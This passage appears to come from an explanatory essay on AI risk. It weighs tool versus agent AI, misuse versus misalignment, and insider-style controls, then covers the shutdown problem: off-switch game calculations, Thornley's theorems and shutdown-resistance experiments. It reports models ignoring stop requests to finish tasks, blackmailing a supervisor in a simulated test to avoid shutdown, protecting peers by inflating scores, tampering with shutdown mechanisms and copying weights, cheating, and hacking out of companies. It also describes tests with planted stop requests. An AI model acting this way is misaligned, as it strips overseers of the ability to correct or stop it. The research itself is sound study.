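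The chess program also shows what the tool view gets right. No chess program has ever tried to stop someone from unplugging it, because it models only the game. A machine that pursues a goal can be dangerous outside its task only if it also has a model of the world that includes people, computers and its own operation, which is why Carlsmith made such a model one of his conditions. A missile lacks one, but an agent built on a language model has at least a rough one, since it learned from text about nearly everything, including off switches.

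Zador and LeCun are right that nobody bred these models to fight for rank. But the models learned from the writing of humans, who did evolve to do so, and Kutasov and colleagues traced some of Claude 4's misbehaviour to patterns in such text. LeCun's own design for future AI, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a machine that plans its actions to minimise a built-in cost, which makes it goal-directed by any ordinary standard. He expects engineers to choose the cost well enough to keep the machine safe, so he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether developers can give a system the aims they intend.

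Critics of the industry sometimes also distinguish harm from malice. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, complains that press predictions of AI catastrophe are rooted in science fiction. But Butterick considers a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from "sci-fi-style malignant agency", and finds it plausible that AI could hack its way out of its container.

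### Whether engineers can build AI as a tool

If the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, engineers could try to build AI without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. He compared two kinds of program that calculate which action would best achieve some result. An agent carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and a person decides what to do. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route but doesn't drive the car.

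Yudkowsky replied the same year that a person who can't understand a plan can't usefully approve it. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but someone who asks for a new medicine and gets a design no chemist can follow has to either trust it or discard it. If people routinely trust such plans, they end up carrying out the plans of a system whose reasoning nobody checks. Karnofsky's distinction works well when answers are easy to judge but gives much less protection elsewhere.

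In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected many separate AI services rather than one general mind. Each would have a limited task, such as translating documents or testing software, and limited time and computing power. A service could far surpass any human at its task and still stop once it delivered the result. A collection of such services could even do the work of improving AI, so Good's intelligence explosion would not need a machine that rewrites itself. Drexler did not deny that someone could build a general agent, but he argued that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without one, and could use the services to defend themselves if one appeared.

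AI companies instead train one general model at great expense and sell it for translation, programming and nearly everything else, because skills learned on one kind of task help with others. Anyone who runs such a model can still impose Drexler's limits on time and budget, but these are now optional settings that the operator can change.

The most developed recent proposal is the "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. The proposed system has two parts, one that produces theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It is meant to have no goals beyond giving accurate probabilities. It uses several theories, weighted by how well they fit the evidence, rather than only the best one.

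A small example shows why the weighting matters. Suppose another AI proposes an action, and the Scientist AI has two theories about the result. It gives the first theory a probability of 95%, and under that theory the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. It gives the second theory 5%, and under that one the chance of harm is 40%. The overall chance of harm is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.021

or about 2%. If the operators have set a limit of 1%, the system blocks the action. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would have reported 0.1% and let the action through. Bengio hopes to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail in this way, so that it would be useful even in a world where other companies go on building agents.

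Nobody can list every theory that fits the data, so a real version would need a trained network to approximate the sum, and the approximation might be worst in unfamiliar situations, where the guardrail matters most. A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent by asking it which command would best achieve some result and running its answers in a loop. Hobbyists did roughly this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, releasing a program called Auto-GPT about two weeks after the model came out. A Scientist AI would stay a tool only as long as everyone with access to it chose not to turn it into an agent.

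#### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has a similar ambition. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very advanced systems that tend to be specific to one domain, rather than an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". On 14 September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models and opened it to six weeks of public comment. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

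*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company's draft code starts from the principle that AI must always be subordinate to people. Under the draft, models must keep to what their operators request and may not expand those goals on their own. They must keep their reasoning visible, and they may not conceal actions or resist correction, modification or a complete shutdown by authorised people. If a model hands part of a job to another AI, the second system must work under limits at least as strict and must also obey a shutdown. Some prohibitions, including those on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, also bind users and operators, who cannot switch them off.

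Several of these rules, such as those against expanding goals or hiding reasoning, would be odd ones to write for a tool. Microsoft evidently thinks its models could do these things, and MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports that the draft calls containing, controlling and aligning superintelligence "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". So the company hopes to make AI a tool and does not assume that it already is one. Bengio and Drexler look for safety in how a system is built, whereas a code of conduct works only if training gets the model to follow it and, as Lindsey described, such training often fails to carry over to new situations.

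#### The pressure to build agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known reason to doubt that tools would stay tools, which is that agents would be more profitable. First, a person who must approve every step is slow and expensive, so a trading firm whose software only recommends trades will lose to a firm whose software makes them. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that only receives what people give it.

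Ten years later, both halves look largely correct. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies already give agents access to their most sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions on our behalf". Microsoft wants its own models to have limited autonomy. Rewarding models for finishing tasks that take many steps and tools has also produced much of their recent progress in programming.

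Gwern's argument has exceptions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, takes no actions, yet it earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Pure tools do well where the answer itself is valuable and people have time to use it. The pressure towards agents is strongest where human checking costs more than the occasional mistake. It affects every company in a market, because one that sells only tools loses customers to one that sells agents. Keeping AI as a tool is technically possible, but it would need either a law or an agreement among competitors, and the industry is moving towards agents.

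### Whether the danger lies in the people who use it

Like Franzen, many researchers worry more about murderous owners than about disobedient machines. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues from Google and universities in Montreal called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and argued that attention to it could crowd out work on surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They accepted that AI might kill millions of people by accident, but thought this more likely with flawed, fairly stupid systems. Their example was the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which needs only a fixed set of conditions and a tape memory.

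They considered how one species has driven another to extinction, by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and concluded that AI could do none of these on its own. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligent AI would presumably see that it depends on people and try to preserve them. To survive without people, it would need fully automated mines, factories, shipping and power stations, and each large step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

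This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no desires, since it assumes that an AI would reason about its own survival and act accordingly. And while an AI that needs people's labour has a reason not to exterminate them, that doesn't give it a reason to let them make the decisions. A farmer who depends on cattle keeps them alive without putting them in charge. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs, and recommend education and software against manipulation, much like present defences against phishing. Those measures are sensible, but phishing still succeeds despite such defences.

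They also compare the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a tiny probability seem decisive. The comparison is fair against anyone who argues from the size of the loss alone. It does not apply to Carlsmith, because his estimate is far from tiny and people insure their houses against much less likely events.

Misuse and misalignment can both occur, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. It is harder to tell which one caused a particular incident. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Investigators would first read its instructions. If someone told it to break in, this was misuse. If nobody did, they could repeatedly give the same model the same job for an honest user and see whether it breaks in again. They could also give a different model the same job from the same user. If only one of the models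 breaks in, the user can't be the source of the difference.

Gray Swan has in effect run that last comparison for cheating, by giving every model the same ordinary tasks. Some models cheated far more often than others, and differences between users can't explain this. The agents on METR's list of incidents weren't told to do what they did either. So harm that no user intended already happens, on a small scale. This doesn't show that it will ever be as large as the harm people do on purpose, and misuse may well be worse at present.

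Many cases will fall between the two. A manager who gives an agent every password in the company and leaves it unsupervised for a weekend has not misused it in Franzen's sense, but has been careless, and Lanier would be right to blame the manager. Assigning blame, however, doesn't identify the cause. When a bridge collapses, a court may hold the engineers responsible, but other engineers still need to find out what failed.

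The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. A model that does exactly what its owner says is the safest one if the main danger is an AI that disobeys, but the worst one if the main danger is the owner. In its draft, Microsoft tries to address both dangers by requiring obedience on most matters and listing a few things that no owner can order. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, rejects the idea of rebellion but agrees that the systems pose risks, which is more defensible than treating every failure as somebody's plan.

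### Models as powerful insiders

Nadella's essay, published on 10 October 2026, offers a way to act without settling whether AI is a tool or an opponent. He proposed that companies treat every advanced model like an employee with access to important systems, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any sufficiently capable actor in that position can make mistakes or be compromised by outsiders. An employee who accidentally deletes a database, one who takes a bribe and a thief with a stolen password all do similar damage, and companies have decades of practice in limiting it. They give each person an identity, restrict their access, record what happens, and keep important systems separate.

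Nadella gave a technical reason for not treating AI like ordinary software. Engineers could trace a traditional program's behaviour to a particular piece of code, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. In Dennett's terms, the design stance works well for a spreadsheet but isn't available for a frontier model. Nadella demanded that models show their reasoning, but warned that nobody yet knows how to make that reasoning consistently faithful. Using a second model to watch the first has a similar weakness, because it can leave a company with "nested black boxes". He concluded that the controls on what a model may access and do must sit outside the model, where it can't alter them, a principle that computer security has followed since the 1970s.

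According to Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026), the proposal has seven rules, including "trust the model the least". Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) stresses his advice that companies deploying AI should not simply rely on the assurances of the firms that make the models. Microsoft sells much of the security software that companies would use to follow this advice, but the advice is still good because the same precautions cover misuse, accidents and misalignment, and companies can take them without first settling philosophical disagreements about desire.

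The comparison with staff fails in a few ways. A human insider works at human speed, fears prison, and can't be in many places at once. Copies of one model can share the same fault, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Security departments also assume that most employees are honest and that a dishonest one usually acts alone, but the agents in Vaid's experiments picked up cheating from each other. Nadella also explicitly set aside "the hard problem of alignment". His controls may hold a misaligned system that is no better than its operators at finding weaknesses in them, but it would not be safe to assume that strong AI is so limited.

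### Whether AI is a normal technology

The most serious version of the tool view concerns how long AI will take to change society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to reject a habit, common among both optimists and pessimists, of treating AI as something like a separate species. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

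Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the rate at which people and organisations change how they work. The last is usually the slowest. American factories had access to electric motors in the 1880s but gained little productivity from them until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around them and retrained the workers. Hospitals, banks and power companies change even more slowly, because their mistakes can have serious consequences and they are closely regulated. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an AI would have to prove itself on unimportant work before anyone gave it control of anything important, so people would have many chances to notice a fault while the harm was still small.

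This directly answers the fifth premise, that nobody will correct the problem before the harm is irreversible. Unlike the claim about desire, this answer can be true even if AI systems have bad aims.

*Prospect* magazine contrasted the paper with the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast. According to *Prospect*, he told The New York Times that researchers were catching AIs in lies and were fairly sure the AIs knew that what they said was false. However, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AI arrived, that strong AI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that alignment was unsolved. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about when strong AI will arrive and how quickly it would change things.

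#### What its defenders now accept

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the position a year and a half after the original essay and announced a research organisation, STABL. It placed the position on a chart whose two axes are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. Many heads of AI companies are high on the first axis and low on the second. More surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics are too, and they concentrate on slowing the models down because they also assume that nothing else will slow the effects. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI are low on the first axis and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want to be high on both.

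Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics answer that clinical trials take years whatever a computer discovers. They think the sceptics are right about the obstacle but should go on to ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

Although the phrase "normal technology" might suggest otherwise, they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and expect very capable models to remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to measure it so that people get early warning. Their evidence so far points against it. They see a widening gap between tasks with an easily checked answer, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers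 firmly rejected them. This is a useful corrective to forecasts based on tests with a fixed answer, although it describes only one year's models in a field that changes quickly.

Their remedy is a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part and resilience, which they call the most neglected, becomes central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover. Hospitals that can work on paper when the computers fail are resilient, and so are software companies that repair flaws within days. The case for it is strong. If capable models will be everywhere, some will be badly trained and some will belong to criminals, so a plan that requires every model to be safe will fail. A working paper system protects a hospital whether a criminal, a misaligned agent or a faulty update disables its computers, so society can pay for resilience without first settling the argument about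 AI's aims.

#### The time that adaptation takes

The usual objection to relying on resilience is that it takes time to build, and people may not have that time. Tuffley's precedent for using a dangerous technology safely was the motor vehicle. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and American law first required seat belts in new cars in 1968. During those sixty years, people learned what made cars dangerous largely from fatal accidents. Learning this way works, though many people die, when each accident is small and the next car is much like the last. It works badly if the technology changes faster than the safety rules, and not at all if nobody recovers from the first big accident. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

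Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more reliably than it delays the harms. A hospital gains from AI only after it has bought a system, trained its doctors and satisfied a regulator, but an agent can break into the hospital's network without the hospital adopting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends on AI systems getting their power from institutions, which is mostly how they get it. But in the summer of 2026, as Clark described it, agents hacked out of one company and into others, which had no chance to be cautious about adopting them. The companies survived, which counts in favour of resilience, but the break-ins show that slow adoption can't be the only protection.

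Kapoor and colleagues could answer that existing defences stopped the damage well short of catastrophe, and that better defences would help more than worrying about AI's aims. That could stop being true if attackers gain more than defenders from each new model. Amodei assumes they will when he forecasts a possible internet takeover within a year. If he is right, a programme to reform institutions over a decade will come too late for that danger, though it may still help with others.

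### Which claim would defeat the argument

Even if AI has no desires, the argument for danger still stands, because none of its five premises is about desire. The objection would have to be that AI systems do not pursue goals at all, and today's agents plainly do. Engineers probably can build AI as a tool, but the second premise is only that many systems will be agents, so the argument fails only if nearly everyone builds tools and keeps them as tools. The claim about misuse would defeat the argument if people were the only source of danger, but agents have already cheated honest users, so AI itself is also a source.

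The claim that institutions set the pace is the only one that, as its defenders state it, would defeat the argument by itself. If people always have time to notice and correct faults, strong AI can have bad aims without causing a catastrophe. But Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed that strong AI arriving soon would not be a normal technology, so even they do not make this claim about the case that worries people most. Having time to correct a system also helps only if the system can't prevent the correction.

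## Whether an AI would resist being switched off

Switching a system off is the simplest way to correct it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a machine could have a reason to resist this even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, which people who doubt the danger often assume it would need. His example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot does not fear death or value its own existence, but if it is clever enough, it will work out that it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

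This is instrumental convergence applied to an off switch. The example depends on the robot caring only about coffee. A robot that also cared what its owner wanted might behave quite differently, and much of the research on shutdown is about how far people could rely on that difference.

### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues turned this worry into an engineering problem, which was how to build a system they called corrigible. According to Thorstad's list of their conditions, such a system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

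Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, narrowed this to three conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. A program that does nothing useful can easily leave the button alone, and the coffee robot is competent, but it is hard to build an agent that meets all three conditions. The second condition forbids causing a press because an agent that preferred to be off could misbehave until somebody pressed the button, and it would then do no useful work.

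Thornley points out that the problem of resisting shutdown doesn't arise for a game-playing program such as DeepMind's MuZero, which has no information about its off switch. When an agent has that information and can affect the switch, whether it shuts down also depends on its goals.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed making machines uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person's decision to use the switch is evidence of what that person wants.

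Their game has one machine and one person. The machine moves first. It can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. Switching off has a payoff of zero.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth

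0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting brings 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, because the person stops the bad action. That is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as acting at once. The machine gains by leaving the switch alone because the person uses it only to prevent outcomes that the machine also wants to avoid.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, sometimes stopping a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one. Waiting is now worth

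0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. A machine that expects its operator to be wrong more often than that will expect to do better by ignoring the operator.

A machine that is certain the action is good values acting at 10 and waiting at 10 × (1 − *e*). It never gains by waiting, and it expects to lose unless the operator never makes mistakes. The table uses the same payoffs for the cases in between.

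| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | none |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula for a machine whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

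incentive to wait = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *r* measures how much the person's willingness to allow an action increases with its quality, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the person has better judgment. If the person's decisions have nothing to do with the quality of the action, *r* is zero and the machine has no reason to wait. It would then sensibly guard against a shutdown, as it would against a power cut caused by lightning.

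A machine should not defer to everyone. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off, because the car can judge what to do better than the toddler can. The same reasoning is more worrying when the machine is a strong AI. As the AI becomes more capable, it may grow more confident in its plans, while its operators may make more mistakes in judging plans they can no longer follow. Both changes would weaken its incentive to defer to them.

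### How far the machine trusts its operator

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which slight distrust of its owner is enough for an AI to act without asking. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is reliable, so in that case Rob asks. But if Rob thinks her answer will misstate her real preference more than about 1.2% of the time, it books without asking. This is a low threshold, because people often misstate their preferences, sometimes even to themselves. It would be lower still if Rob were more confident that the booking was good for Alice.

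Neth accepts that the rational machine in the example would welcome free information about what people want, but points out that a machine that defers also gives up the option of hearing the answer and overruling it. Rob could listen to Alice and book the hotel anyway. Some machines might not even value the information. An agent that is designed to give special weight to the worst case, or that doubts its own ability to update its beliefs correctly, can prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead it.

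The objection is most damaging to the game's purpose. Russell and his colleagues hoped that a machine's uncertainty about human preferences would spare designers from specifying human values exactly. But if the machine's deference depends on how confident it is at the start, designers must instead get its starting beliefs about those preferences right, and Neth sees no reason to think that is any easier.

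Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that a machine with another way of finding out what people want might disable its switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases in which the person and the machine each know things the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the machine defer to the person more or less often, so designers can't assume that a better-informed machine will defer more. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that, when people choose badly, an agent that acts on what it infers they want can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Developers might build such an agent because it would be more useful most of the time.

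These objections rule out a guarantee that Rob will defer, but not a tendency to do so. Neth allows that Rob might still defer most of the time, but worries about the exception that can't be undone. He also points out that nothing in the architecture of current models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value. The game helps designers see what a good reason to defer would look like, but it can't be used to predict whether a given chatbot will stop.

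### Two theorems about resisting shutdown

Thornley asked which agents would interfere with a shutdown button. An agent in his model can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the agent's job is to discover facts, and it expects to discover five in total if it keeps running and two if it shuts down now. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50%. Trying to prevent a press lowers the chance to 10%, and trying to cause one raises it to 90%. On average, the agent would discover 3.5 facts by leaving the button alone, 4.7 by trying to prevent a press and 2.3 by trying to cause one, so it tries to prevent a press.

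The theorem covers many more agents than those that calculate averages. In words, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome in which someone presses it will reliably try to cause a press. This follows from six conditions on the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
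- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It does not mind if probability moves between two prospects that it ranks equally.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

A second theorem shows why it is difficult for an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. Suppose the fact-finder could discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, which gives 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, as any useful fact-finder would. If it can also rank every pair consistently, it can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36. In the other 30 it prefers one of the two runs, so it has a reason to influence the button. Thornley proved in a third theorem that an agent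 willing to give something up now for more later will sometimes give something up now to control the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

The most promising of the six conditions to drop is the last, which developers could do by training an agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley objects that they could not be confident the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in all the circumstances the agent is likely to meet. This objection seems right at present, but it is a judgement about training and doesn't follow from the theorem.

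*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) tried to include training in the mathematics of power-seeking. It used the video game CoinRun, in which an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had fitted its training equally well, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

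Suppose an agent enters a situation unlike any it met in training, where one action shuts it down. If shutting down is the best choice under some goal, that goal must assign a high reward to being off. Swapping this reward with the reward for another new situation, one the agent can return to repeatedly, produces a goal that fits the training just as well, because the agent visited neither situation during training. Under the altered goal, the agent avoids shutdown because it can collect the high reward repeatedly by staying on. If there are *n* such situations, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* altered versions that favour staying on, and at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to stay on, or 90% when *n* is nine.

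Krakovna and Kramár state that their proof assumes the agent learns a goal at all, is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and cannot get back from the new situation to anything familiar. Thorstad used his albino snake example against the assumption of equal likelihood. The proof also has little bearing on an agent whose developers made shutdown requests a regular part of its training, which is an obvious thing for them to do.

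### Interruptions and catastrophes

Thorstad makes the same objection to both theorems as to instrumental convergence, that they don't cover the case that matters, in which an agent refuses an urgent request to stop on the brink of a catastrophe. An agent that only resisted interruptions to its work would be a nuisance rather than an existential risk.

Being told to stop can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. Thornley's agent compares running with stopping before anyone has made a request. An urgent request to stop would be evidence that carrying on could end very badly, and it would give an agent that put any weight on people's wishes a further reason to comply. To get from the theorem to a catastrophe, one must also assume that the agent will be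 badly mistaken about human preferences, or almost indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. Training may well fail to produce agents that always do what people want, but this assumption goes much further, since an agent can be disobedient, like Thorstad's dog, without being dangerous.

He is right that the theorems need this help. His reply works best for an agent that is making an honest mistake, because the agent can learn from a request to stop that it is wrong. The reply is much weaker if the agent already understands the harm and is going ahead anyway. An agent about to cause a catastrophe is also atypical, because it has either failed to foresee the harm or given it too little weight. The dispute is about how likely the second case is, which depends on what aims training produces.

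A catastrophe might also build up through many small steps, in which case the shutdown request that would have prevented it may look like any other interruption. How agents treat ordinary interruptions is therefore relevant, though indirect, evidence.

### Experiments with models from 2025

Thorstad describes the experiment that brought shutdown resistance to wide attention. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve one after another. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

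The researchers then changed the instructions. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% only when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

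Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They ran a similar test with instructions that explained what complying with a shutdown would involve and said that this took priority. All three models they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, stopped resisting, even when told that a better system would replace them. The models also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task was finished, so the two instructions no longer conflicted.

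This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but much weaker evidence against Russell's argument. His coffee robot has no survival instinct either and resists only because it has a job to finish, which is apparently why these models resisted too. Unlike the robot, the models also follow instructions, and they gave a clear instruction to stop more weight than the job. Developers can use this if they foresee the conflict and write the instruction, and if future models still give such instructions more weight than the task.

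Thorstad adds that the test was a single maths task involving no significant harm, and that most of the resistance left after clearer instructions came from one model. These points are fair, but three very capable models resisted about nine times in ten when they had no instruction about shutdown, and most users would not think to write one.

Claude 4's simulated blackmail is harder to explain as confusion. Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave the model fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model thus tried to influence the person who controlled the switch, which Thornley's second condition forbids. A forum post, *ai self preservation is probably due to instruction*, reports that models sometimes turned to blackmail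 when the threat of replacement was the only motive, and that some continued despite explicit warnings in their instructions.

The scenario was contrived, since the researchers put a motive and a means of pressure in the same inbox. Later training eliminated the behaviour in these particular tests. The tests still show that a model can find a way to resist shutdown by pressuring people, without touching the switch.

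Models may also resist the shutdown of other models. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes findings in which models protected others from shutdown by inflating their scores, tampering with shutdown mechanisms and copying weights, often without any explicit incentive. If this behavior is common, a company would be unwise to let one model decide whether another should keep running.

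### Tests of newer models

The largest test so far is more reassuring, at least for the simplest kind of shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested seven newer models. They took recordings of agents in the middle of programming jobs, inserted a request to stop, and noted what the model did next. They used 50 jobs from each of three collections: two standard benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and a set of real developers' sessions (SWE-chat). They tried each of six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

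An agent has good reason to be wary of a message telling it to stop, because an outsider may have planted it. The researchers therefore let the agents check a digital signature that showed whether a request came from the real operator. With this check, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time in each setting.

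In smaller experiments, the researchers removed the check. They also hid false requests, which the agents were supposed to ignore, in files and data the agents were reading. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
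| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The results fit the off-switch game surprisingly well. An agent that can't tell its operator from an impostor has less reason to trust a shutdown signal, and most models were more likely to carry on when they couldn't check who sent it. Fable 5's 23% looks less worrying given that it almost never obeyed a planted request. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everyone, including people who had no right to stop it. A company that judged its models only by how readily they stopped would pick the one an attacker could most easily disable.

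Some agents confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure to comply. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check, but these were less than 1% of all the tests there. The agents often explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When a message told Kimi K3 that it had used most of its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Agents were most willing to stop when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This again suggests that they resist in order to finish their work, because a cancelled task leaves them nothing to finish.

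When agents had no signature check, 77% of those that failed to comply kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the resistance.

Grok 4 resisted shutdown more than any other model in the maths experiment, but about a year later Grok 4.6 complied with nearly every request that it could verify. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the change is hard to reconcile with the idea that models inevitably become harder to stop as they become more capable.

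Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher, so the agents may have recognised those as tests. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, about the same as records of real use. Four of the seven models complied every time in these more realistic sessions, so their good behaviour probably doesn't depend entirely on recognising a test.

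The researchers acknowledge a more serious limit. They measured only what an agent does once a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The agents were also pursuing assigned tasks, and an agent with misaligned aims of its own might have stronger reasons to resist. The results therefore bear mainly on Thornley's first condition, that the agent shuts down when asked, and much less on the second, that it leaves the decision to people.

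### Designs that accept or seek shutdown

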